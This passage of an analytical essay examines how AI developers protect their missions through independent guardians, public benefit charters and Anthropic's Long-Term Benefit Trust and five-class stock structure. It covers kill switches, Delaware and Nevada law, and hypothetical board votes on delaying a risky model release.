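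The board sued Unilever the next month, settled in December, and sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out the settlement. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

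### Why insulation can hurt the mission too

Fried and Reiter call the arrangement a failure because the directors did "double trouble," harming investors and also getting the opposite of what they thought their mission required. If the directors had cost Unilever money but stopped the sales, one could say the arrangement had worked as its designers intended. Fried and Reiter find the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, after which Sam Altman kept his job and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost theirs.

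The boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI could each start a fight but lacked the power to win it, because Unilever still controlled the assets it gave to Zinger and OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft. Directors who had to keep investors' support might have discovered the limits of their power earlier and in private. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's board may have misjudged its power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

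They doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors. That is plausible, but those directors might never have raised the objection. An ordinary company avoids the risk of a reckless guardian partly because it gives nobody the job of objecting.

Fried and Reiter also question how much a careful guardian can achieve alone. Even if guardians with excellent judgment make a company abandon a profitable but dangerous project for the sake of its mission, a competitor without guardians can take it up. This argument is less persuasive where the danger comes from the company's own carelessness, such as poor security around a model it has already trained, because the company can reduce that danger whatever its competitors do.

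### A guardian that investors can remove

For companies that want guardians anyway, Fried and Reiter favor a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of stockholders end the arrangement. Anthropic's stockholders have this power over the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The switch is meant to work mainly as a threat. Directors of an ordinary company cannot defy a simple majority of the votes for long. Guardians subject to a kill switch can withstand opposition from a simple majority, but not from nearly everyone. Fried and Reiter expect this to discourage unreasonable decisions while still allowing some decisions that cost investors money.

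They admit that it also weakens the guardians' ability to carry out their mission and makes the guardians more likely to do too little. They warn regulators that a kill switch "would substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society." They say they don't know whether the full insulation of OpenAI's guardians is good for society. Their preference for a removable guardian is therefore based mostly on the risk to companies and investors.

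Fried and Reiter think that a supermajority of stockholders is unlikely to oppose the guardians when humanity really is in danger, and that stockholders who wanted to might hold back for fear of public criticism or government action.

This works if everyone can see the danger. But suppose guardians want to delay a model for six months because some tests suggest it could help criminals attack power grids. Investors think the tests are unreliable and know that a competitor is about to release a similar model. Nobody can be sure beforehand whether the guardians are overreacting or are the only people who have understood the problem, and stockholders can use the kill switch in either case.

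Fried told Gioino that if investors really dislike what guardians are planning, "I expect the guardians will back off." He meant this as a point in the arrangement's favor, but it is the main flaw for anyone who wants guardians to stop a dangerous but popular release. The size of the supermajority needed to remove a guardian matters a great deal, since a guardian is much more secure if removal takes 90% of the votes than if it takes 60%. Anthropic had not disclosed its figure when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026.

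### How much three companies can prove

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that fit their definition: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have mission bodies but no outside investors. They also leave out Hershey and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, because the trust and the foundation that control them depend on the companies' profits and so have much the same interests as other stockholders.

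These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave only two companies with fully insulated guardians. Both had a crisis, one of them after about 21 quiet years. Ordinary companies also have boardroom fights and plans that backfire, and the paper doesn't compare how often these happen in each kind of company. OpenAI is also an awkward example because it got its guardians by starting as a nonprofit and never chose them as the best way to run a company with investors.

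The harm to investors is also less certain than the story suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value soon after the 2021 announcement, but it published disappointing results at about the same time, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when even more other factors could have contributed. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but the headline of the Reuters report cited in the paper mentions a "GSK debacle" (Unilever's failed attempt to buy a consumer health business) and the arrival of an activist investor. At OpenAI, the guardians put investors' money at risk, but investors did not lose all of it.

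The independent directors at Ben & Jerry's may not have been fully insulated either, since Magnum eventually got them off the board. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of this is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone involved had acted as if nobody could remove the directors.

Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers. This is a reason to be cautious about the paper's interpretation of events, particularly where it relies on Unilever's court filings.

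The case shows that guardians can make things worse by their own standards, a possibility their supporters seldom discuss. It is much weaker evidence that they usually will, and it does not show that the public would be safer with an ordinary company. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose fully insulated guardians in the future. So far, the founders who left OpenAI after its crisis fit that prediction. Gioino points out that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave their new companies a guardian, though Murati chose a public benefit corporation.

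## The case for a public benefit charter

A public benefit corporation (PBC) suits founders who want legal protection for their mission without giving anyone outside the company power over it. The charter states the mission, and stockholders still elect the board. Supporters think this is enough because directors can turn down profitable but harmful business without breaching their duties, and there is no guardian of the mission to fight investors, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did.

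The form is also easy to explain to investors. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that becoming a PBC would let it raise money on "conventional terms." The following May, Sam Altman said raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company," but cited OpenAI's mission as a reason not to become one (Fortune, 2025).

### What directors gain

Assemblyman David Bobzien sponsored Nevada's version of the law to address the conflict between doing the right thing and doing the profitable one. He opened a 2013 hearing in the Nevada Legislature by saying that most people are surprised to hear what happens when a company must choose between them.

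The usual example is Craigslist, the classified advertising website. Its founders wanted to keep the site true to its mission, while eBay, a minority stockholder, wanted to make more money from it. The founders adopted a "poison pill", which makes it extremely expensive for a stockholder to increase its stake. As Variant recounts, a Delaware court struck down the pill in 2010 because directors of a for-profit company cannot protect a "culture" at stockholders' expense.

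The directors of a PBC would have had a better argument, because they could have said that the site's character served a benefit named in the charter and that they had weighed this benefit against eBay's financial interest. They would still have had to show that they were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

Most safety decisions also serve an ordinary company's long-term value, so this permission matters only for the rest. Suppose an AI developer has a model that would earn $2 billion in its first year, but tests suggest that it would also help criminals commit frauds that nobody could trace to the company. If an ordinary company's directors expect no lawsuits and no lost customers, they will struggle to find a reason to hold the model back that benefits stockholders, while a PBC's directors don't need such a reason.

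PBC status gives directors similar freedom in a takeover. They need not seek only the best price, so they could prefer a buyer they trust with a dangerous technology, or refuse to sell at all. But a hostile buyer that acquires a majority of the votes can usually replace the board, so this protection depends on enough stockholders refusing to sell.

### What Delaware requires

A company can choose almost any mission. Under the Delaware Code, a public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders' own, including artistic, scientific and technological effects. Nobody checks whether the benefit named in the charter is specific enough to rule anything out.

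Directors also have more protection than the loose standard for their decisions suggests. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, which matters at startups, where directors may hold very valuable stock. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware companies commonly exempt directors from damages for other kinds of mistake, so such a director would usually owe nothing, though a court could still order the company to change course.

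This protects directors equally whether they give up profit for the mission or the mission for profit.

The report to stockholders, due at least every two years, must contain four things:

- the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects
- the standards the board uses to measure progress
- facts about how well the company has met the objectives
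- an assessment of its success

The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so it can pick ones that are easy to meet. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Many other states required outside evaluations and public reports every year, according to *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020), a note by the law firm Goodwin.

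Delaware has also made the status easier to drop. Until July 2020, a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to become a PBC or to stop being one. It now needs only a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Founders can write a higher threshold into the charter, but by default the same majority that elects the board can also drop the mission.

### Who can take the directors to court

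Stockholders of a private company can sue over the balance only if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or as a group. Thinking Machines Lab was valued at $12 billion when it raised its first $2 billion, so a 2% stake was worth $240 million. An employee with a modest amount of stock could not sue unless much larger holders joined the suit.

A stock market listing lowers the barrier a great deal, because stockholders of a listed company need either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Take a listed company worth $1.5 trillion whose shares trade at $83:

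- 2% of $1.5 trillion is $30 billion
- $2 million ÷ $83 is about 24,100 shares

Those 24,100 shares are about 0.00013% of the company, so a fairly small fund or a group of wealthy individuals could bring a case. The $2 million threshold is the easier one to meet at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

An AI company's board could probably defeat most claims that reach court by producing minutes of a meeting at which it discussed the risks, because the standard for directors is loose.

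### Nevada's stricter version

xAI used Nevada's law, which looks stricter in most respects. The comparison below draws on Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* (2024).

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Required benefit | At least one specific benefit, which the company chooses | A positive impact on society and the environment as a whole; specific benefits are optional |
| Directors' duty | Balance three interests | Consider shareholders, workers, customers, communities, the environment and the company's own long-term interests, among other things |
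| Report | At least every two years, to stockholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
| Outside standard | Optional | Required, but no outside audit |
| Vote to drop the status | Majority of outstanding shares | Two-thirds of every class of shares, including classes that normally have no vote |
| Who can sue | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in shares if the company is listed | A holder of 2% of any class, any director, 5% owners of a parent company, and anyone the company's articles name |

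The board of a Nevada benefit corporation must also state each year whether the company materially failed to pursue its public benefit and, if so, how. The company can assess itself, but it must use a standard written by an independent body. The Decoder overstated this requirement when it reported that xAI would need an outsider to assess its compliance every year.

Nevada's law is weaker in one way, because owning $2 million in shares does not by itself qualify a shareholder to sue. If the $1.5 trillion company in the example were a Nevada company with one class of stock, a shareholder would need $30 billion in shares to sue. Under either law, a successful plaintiff should not expect much money. Nevada rules out damages for failing to create a public benefit, though a court can make the losing side pay the plaintiff's expenses.

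### xAI

According to Fan and Nguyen, Elon Musk started xAI to offer an alternative to large technology companies, which he believed put profit ahead of AI safety. He also complained that other developers trained their models to be "politically correct" and said he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI." Neither aim requires a benefit corporation, and Musk does not seem to have explained publicly why he chose one.

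Musk was xAI's only director. Nevada law lets any director sue a benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but at xAI he would have been challenging his own decisions. A shareholder with a large enough stake could also have sued, but people who invest in Musk's companies generally do so because they want him in charge.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024, after little more than a year. In the same month it announced a $6 billion funding round from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. It is tempting to conclude that the investors demanded the change, but there is no public evidence that they did. If xAI followed the statute, holders of at least two-thirds of every class of its shares agreed to it. Nevada's higher threshold therefore did nothing to save the status, because the people who could have blocked the change did not want to.

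The timing suggests that xAI may also have dropped the status because of the reporting requirement. A Nevada benefit corporation must normally send out its annual report within 120 days of the end of its financial year. If xAI's year ended in December, its first report was due in late April 2024, shortly before it dropped the status. It is unclear whether xAI produced one.

Outsiders were slow to notice that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status. Fan and Nguyen's article, published in spring 2025, still described xAI as a benefit corporation, and so did Fortune that May. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that CNBC eventually found the change in Nevada's public filings. For about a year, xAI kept the good reputation that comes with the status without having to meet its obligations.

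When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, xAI was no longer a benefit corporation. If it had been, a merger that ended that status would have needed the same two-thirds vote of every class.

### Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022 with a social purpose in its charter. The company built Pi, a chatbot designed to be a kind and supportive companion. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman describes how he and his colleagues at DeepMind had tried for years to protect its mission by agreeing on a more independent structure with Google, its owner, but failed. He also argues for companies that combine profit with a social purpose.

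In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff to run its own consumer AI business. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection remained a PBC under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI systems to businesses.

Microsoft never bought Inflection, so the company's stockholders did not have to approve a merger. Britain's competition regulator still decided that the hiring amounted to a merger, but let the deal stand. The board had to balance the three interests when it agreed to the license, but refusing would not have kept the staff, who were free to resign. A board can reject an offer for the company's shares much more easily than it can stop a rival from hiring all its key staff.

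Inflection's experience weakens the claim that the PBC form lets an AI startup stay independent, since so much of the startup's value is in a few dozen people. It does not show that the PBC is worse than the other forms, because an ordinary company would have been just as exposed to losing its staff, and a mission guardian could not have forbidden them to leave either. The stated mission didn't prevent the change in business, because a company can claim to improve "human well-being and productivity" by selling office software as easily as by selling an AI companion.

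### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, started in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, eWeek reported. The company explains its mission by saying that a few top laboratories hold most of the knowledge about how to train advanced AI, which limits public debate and makes it harder for people to use AI well. That is a reason to publish research and sell adaptable tools, but it doesn't explain the choice of legal form, about which Murati has said little.

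The voting arrangements are more unusual than the charter. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), citing The Information, reports that the funding round Murati negotiated in spring 2025 was to give her a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. She could then outvote the rest of the board even if it were united against her. The founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. If the team held just 1% of all shares, it would have 100 votes for every 99 held by everyone else. It could then decide by itself whether to keep the PBC status, unless the charter gives other stockholders a separate vote.

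Investors disagreed about whether this was sensible. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures told Garfinkle that the arrangement stops investors from taking over a board as they collect seats in each funding round. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that a board has no real function if one founder can win every vote. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures suggested that investors might accept the terms anyway because, if the company failed, they could expect someone like Microsoft to pay $1 billion or $2 billion for the team, and so get their money back.

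Butler's reasoning fits what had happened to Inflection a year earlier. It also means that investors in a PBC may be counting from the start on an outcome in which the staff leave and the mission remains only in the charter of the company they left.

Murati's control protects the mission from investors, who can't replace her with someone more interested in profit. The benefit clause also gives her a legal defense if they complain. But nobody can hold her to the mission if she changes her mind, so the arrangement depends on her judgment.

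Murati has made much the same point about AI companies in general. When asked whether the public should trust Altman and other AI leaders, she said in a Bloomberg interview, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), that decision-making "should not hinge on one person" and that well-intentioned people can misjudge the consequences of their decisions. If the reported terms are still in force, her own company does not meet that standard.

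Garfinkle notes that founders have to keep earning such control, because later investors will ask for more conventional terms if the company's results are mediocre. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that Thinking Machines Lab was in talks in September 2026 to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. An investor providing that much of the money would be in a good position to ask for more conventional terms.

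### The record outside AI

PBCs have existed for longer in other industries, and several have sold shares to the public. In February 2021, a few months after Delaware lowered the vote required to convert, Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became the first listed company to become a PBC. Nearly all the votes cast were in favor. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, was already a PBC when it listed its shares later that year.

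These companies show that ordinary stock market investors will own shares in a PBC. They are weaker evidence that the form changes what a company does, because their missions rarely conflict with their business. Veeva promises to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs, which a successful software company would do anyway. Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for each pair it sells, but customers like this, and the company uses it in its advertising. An AI developer has a harder problem when the abilities that make a model valuable also make it dangerous.

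The evidence on reporting is old but discouraging. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined, in some of the first states to adopt the form, had published the required annual report. Many were tiny businesses that may not have known about the requirement, so a large AI company with a legal department would probably do better. Delaware's reports are harder to study because companies can keep them private.

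Lawsuits have been even rarer. Delaware's first ruling on the duties of PBC directors took thirteen years to arrive. Directors may have behaved well, but it is at least as likely that few stockholders met the ownership requirement, and that those who did saw little chance of winning or just wanted the company to make money.

### Is it ethics-washing?

Critics call it ethics-washing when a company uses the public benefit label to look responsible without accepting any real limit on its behavior. Variant makes the point most directly in its essay, complaining that nobody enforces the mission. The company can still mention its status to customers, recruits and regulators, most of whom will never see a report on whether it has done any good.

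xAI is the best example for the critics, since its reputation as a benefit corporation outlasted the legal status. But it also raises a problem for them. If the status cost nothing and made the company look good, xAI had little reason to give it up. Somebody there apparently thought that the obligations were worth escaping, even though they were weak and Musk controlled the board. Nevada's public annual report may have been the burden, in which case a Delaware PBC would have had less to escape from.

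Defenders of the form reply that permission to consider the public is valuable even when nobody can compel directors to use it. Before a board delays a profitable product, it will usually ask its lawyers whether it may. Lawyers at an ordinary company will tell it to find a reason that benefits stockholders, while lawyers at a PBC can say yes without one. This permission also helps a director in the minority, because colleagues cannot dismiss a concern about the public as outside the board's responsibilities.

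A public benefit charter allows directors to weigh public benefit against shareholder returns, but investors who care only about returns can elect a board that won't do so. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest AI companies that use the form, have not relied on it alone. Anthropic lets a trust elect part of its board, and OpenAI has a nonprofit parent and a stricter rule for safety decisions.

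## The case for a trust with power over the board

Anthropic agrees with critics of the public benefit corporation (PBC) that a charter allows directors to protect the public but gives them little reason to do so when it is expensive. It made this argument in September 2023, when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors.

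### Anthropic's reasons

The argument starts from externalities, the effects a company has on people who, unlike its customers, workers and suppliers, can't bargain with it. Anthropic expects the usual rules of corporate governance to serve those people worse as the effects on them grow. It thinks AI's effects may be larger than any other industry's, and lists national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity itself, along with enormous benefits to health and safety. Banks and weapons manufacturers also endanger outsiders, but they are constrained by laws and social norms, which Anthropic thought had not caught up with AI.

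Directors have an incentive to favor stockholders because stockholders can elect, remove and sue them, and because companies often pay directors partly in stock. A public benefit charter changes none of this. Anthropic therefore wanted part of its board to depend on someone other than ordinary stockholders. It described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes but does not gain from a higher share price.

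Anthropic expected to need the trust only in extreme cases. It wrote that public benefit and commercial success seldom conflict in day-to-day decisions, because its safety research requires advanced models and the revenue to build them. But executives might prefer to release a new model before a competitor does, for example, and the trust could make sure they had a reason to test it carefully for catastrophic risks or secure it against theft by a foreign government.

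The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is less certain to work. Trustees with no financial interest have one less reason to favor profit, but they may still be poorly informed or timid, and the public can't vote them out if they are. Fried and Reiter's complaint about guardians who answer to nobody applies here, though less than at Ben & Jerry's, because Anthropic's stockholders can abolish the trust if enough of them agree.

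### From one seat to four

Before announcing the trust, Anthropic had provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in its first investment documents, in 2021. The committee would not elect a director until 2023, and the company used the interval to redesign it with outside lawyers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by three of those lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains how the new version worked. In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trustees to hold. The stock let them elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

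Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. It said it was delaying this because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure and thought a young company works best when few people have to agree. It expected checks on the company to matter more as its effects on society grew.

The board has since grown to seven members. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026, more than a year before the deadline.

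Having the right to elect four directors is different from having four directors on the board. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong by loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, sets out who elected the other six:

- The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.
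- Holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

The trust's directors therefore held half of the filled seats for about five months. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier LessWrong post, had complained about a previous delay, in which the trust left another seat unfilled. Such delays weaken the trust because its main power is to choose directors.

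Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. These rights don't let the trustees veto a decision themselves, but advance notice gives their directors a chance to oppose it.

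### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Only one of them, the chair, was still a trustee in October 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Trustee in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Yes, since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Headed RAND, a policy research organization, when appointed | No |
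| Kanika Bahl | Headed Evidence Action, a global health nonprofit, when appointed | No |
| Paul Christiano | Founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety | No |
| Zach Robinson | Was interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US when appointed | No |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-led California's working group on advanced AI models | No |
| Richard Fontaine | Heads the Center for a New American Security | Yes |
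| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Yes, since June 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security | Yes, since October 2026 |

The fifth position was vacant. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the latest appointment five days before Anthropic made its stock market filing public.

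The trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote. Each serves a one-year term, and the others can reappoint a colleague indefinitely. The short term is meant to make them evaluate one another often. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, and Zinner adds that they must notify the board committee that handles nominations. Morley and colleagues compare this selection process to the way directors of a nonprofit hospital choose their successors.

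Under these rules, the company can't choose new trustees, but it chose the first ones and can comment on each later appointment. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

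Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue careless trustees, the trust's founding agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. These are the parties the trustees are supposed to restrain. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an initial suspicion that this was a loophole, but cites an independent source who said such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only when trustees break the rules. This eases the concern that investors will sue trustees for being too strict, but still leaves nobody outside the company who can sue them for being too lenient.

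### How to change or abolish the trust

Anthropic wanted a trust that would be hard to get rid of in a crisis but possible to repair if the design turned out to be bad. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend its powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors agree to it, but only until the trust can elect a majority of the board.
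- A supermajority of stockholders agrees to it, even if the trustees object.

The time limit in the second route makes sense, because once the trustees choose most of the directors, the board and the trustees are no longer independent of each other. Anthropic calls the third route a "failsafe". The supermajority it requires was to increase as the trust gained seats.

Anthropic didn't say in 2023 how large the supermajority was, which drew criticism. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few large investors could have reached the threshold together, the trust would have existed only as long as they approved of it.

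*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later quoted two alternative thresholds from one of Anthropic's older charters, though its writer wasn't sure that they were the failsafe. One combined the founders' shares with half of the earliest preferred stock and three quarters of the other voting preferred stock. The other was 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's own. In the September 2026 charter, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust without its consent, and inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

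The 85% figure appears again in accounts of the stock market filing. According to Phoenix, a Chinese news site relaying TechCrunch, once the founders' special voting power has ended, the trust will continue until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves. That threshold is close to the secure end of the range. Stockholders with a little over 15% of the votes could block a stockholder vote to end the trust, and if the rule counts all outstanding shares, as the older charter did, not voting would have the same effect as voting to keep it.

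So the early criticism is now much weaker when applied to outside investors. But the filing also gave the founders a great deal of power, and they are now the most likely to win a dispute with the trust.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes for its November 2026 listing and sold only one to the public. The table follows the October filing, with some details from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

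| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
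| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board; no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The trust's power and the founders' 50.1% in the table apply to different votes. The founders' percentage is their share of the general vote, which decides ordinary stockholder proposals and elects three directors. The trust's share has no part in that vote and can be used only to elect directors to the trust's own seats (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Together, the trust and the founders can elect the whole board.

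Anthropic's largest outside owners, Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Zinner puts their stakes after the listing at 14.6% and 13.4%, or 28% together. They have other influence because Anthropic depends on them for computing power and financing, but they can't replace a director. If either sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares with votes.

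Buyers of Class A stock don't get much more say. Anthropic warned them in the filing that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any stockholder vote. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares had their own board seat. Now the founders' single share carries enough votes to decide all three seats that the trust doesn't fill.

Founder control of this kind is common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual because its founders share the arrangement with a trust.

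### The founders' share and their giving pledges

In the filing, Anthropic called its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each owns a small share of the company for a technology founder. Dario Amodei had about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without special votes, the founders would therefore have lost control to their investors.

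Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth, which is probably not very different for these seven people. Ordinarily, founders who give away stock also give away votes, but the 50.1% belongs to a separate share, so Anthropic's founders can make these gifts and keep control.

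A founder may keep some votes even after the stock has gone to charity. The exhibits to the filing show that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Unlike the trustees, the founders would still have a personal financial interest in the company after fulfilling their pledges. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares. A founder who gives away 80% of them would keep 48 million, worth about $4 billion at the $83 offer price. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. These shares carry no general vote, so the fund doesn't change who controls the company.

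A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if four founders can't agree on a board candidate and she gets 60% of the Class A votes, she also gets 60% of the Class F votes and wins with 60% of the total. Class A stockholders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are divided, though the founders still vote their own Class A shares, which number about 1.7 billion.

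The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Phoenix adds that the founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing. Until either happens, the holding company could shrink to three founders, and any two of them, as a majority, could cast 50.1% of the votes in a company that Reuters expected to be worth $1.5 trillion.

After the founders' share lapses, the directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, with one group up for election at a time. Companies once used such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs more than one election to replace most of the directors. The trust stays in place, so its influence should increase as the founders leave.

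### A dispute on a board of seven

Anthropic states in the filing that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" directors who make up a majority of the authorized board. Ortutay describes a power that sounds weaker. By her account, the trust alone elects three directors, stockholders elect three more, and the trust nominates the seventh, whom a board committee must accept. She reports that the founders are likely to control this committee. Daniela Amodei is on it, although she is an executive. Nasdaq's rules would normally forbid this, but they make an exception for a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board.

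Both descriptions are accurate. The seventh director holds one of the trust's four seats, so the trust elects four of the seven directors, but it can choose freely for only three of those seats. Phoenix reports that if the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the question. The same procedure applies if the trust wants to remove the seventh director without alleging misconduct.

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would earn a great deal of money. Some tests suggest that it could help people build biological weapons, and the company's scientists disagree about how much weight to give those results. Management wants to release the model next week, but the trustees think the company should wait six months. In this example, the directors elected by stockholders agree with management, and the trust's three freely chosen directors want to wait, except where the table shows a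 change of mind.

| Situation | Votes to wait | Votes to release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seventh director wants to wait | 4 | 3 | The company waits |
| The seventh director wants to release | 3 | 4 | The company releases the model |
| The seventh seat is empty | 3 | 3 | No majority to stop the release |
| The seventh director wants to wait, but one of the other three changes her mind | 3 | 4 | The company releases the model |

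In the second case, the trustees could try to replace the seventh director. Siding with management is hardly misconduct, so the trustees would need the committee's approval, and if the committee refused, the staff would decide. Employees might side with the trustees, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they know the founders much better, and many own stock that would rise in value if the model sold well, so they might side with the founders instead.

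The fourth case shows that the trustees can't give their directors orders. A director has to weigh the competing interests herself, and may honestly decide that the tests are unconvincing. The trustees could then replace her, as Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained to Ortutay, but he doubted that they could always remove a majority of the board. A week may also be too short to find a new director.

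An empty seat favors management. The founders can't fill it themselves because the trust holds the nomination, so neither side has a majority. But management already runs the company, so anyone who wants to stop it needs one more vote than it has. The earlier charter made this advantage explicit by letting the chief executive break ties. If the new charter keeps that rule, Dario Amodei decides the third case.

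All of this assumes that the board votes on the release. Boards can normally overrule executives, but somebody has to bring them the question. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for management to leave such decisions to the board. When Bernanke joined the trust in June 2026, Anthropic described it as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI," but the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy and can act as a check only through the directors.

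The trust's directors do have one advantage apart from their votes. In October, both members of the board's committee on safety and risk, Narasimhan and Liddell, were from the trust's side. They are well placed to hear about a worrying test result early and raise it with the rest of the board.

### Can the founders and employees override it?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, read the filing closely and thinks the founders will run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts. He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that they can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The dispute over the seventh director shows how this could happen without anyone abolishing the trust or amending its agreement, since the founders would only need the committee to say no and the employees to agree.

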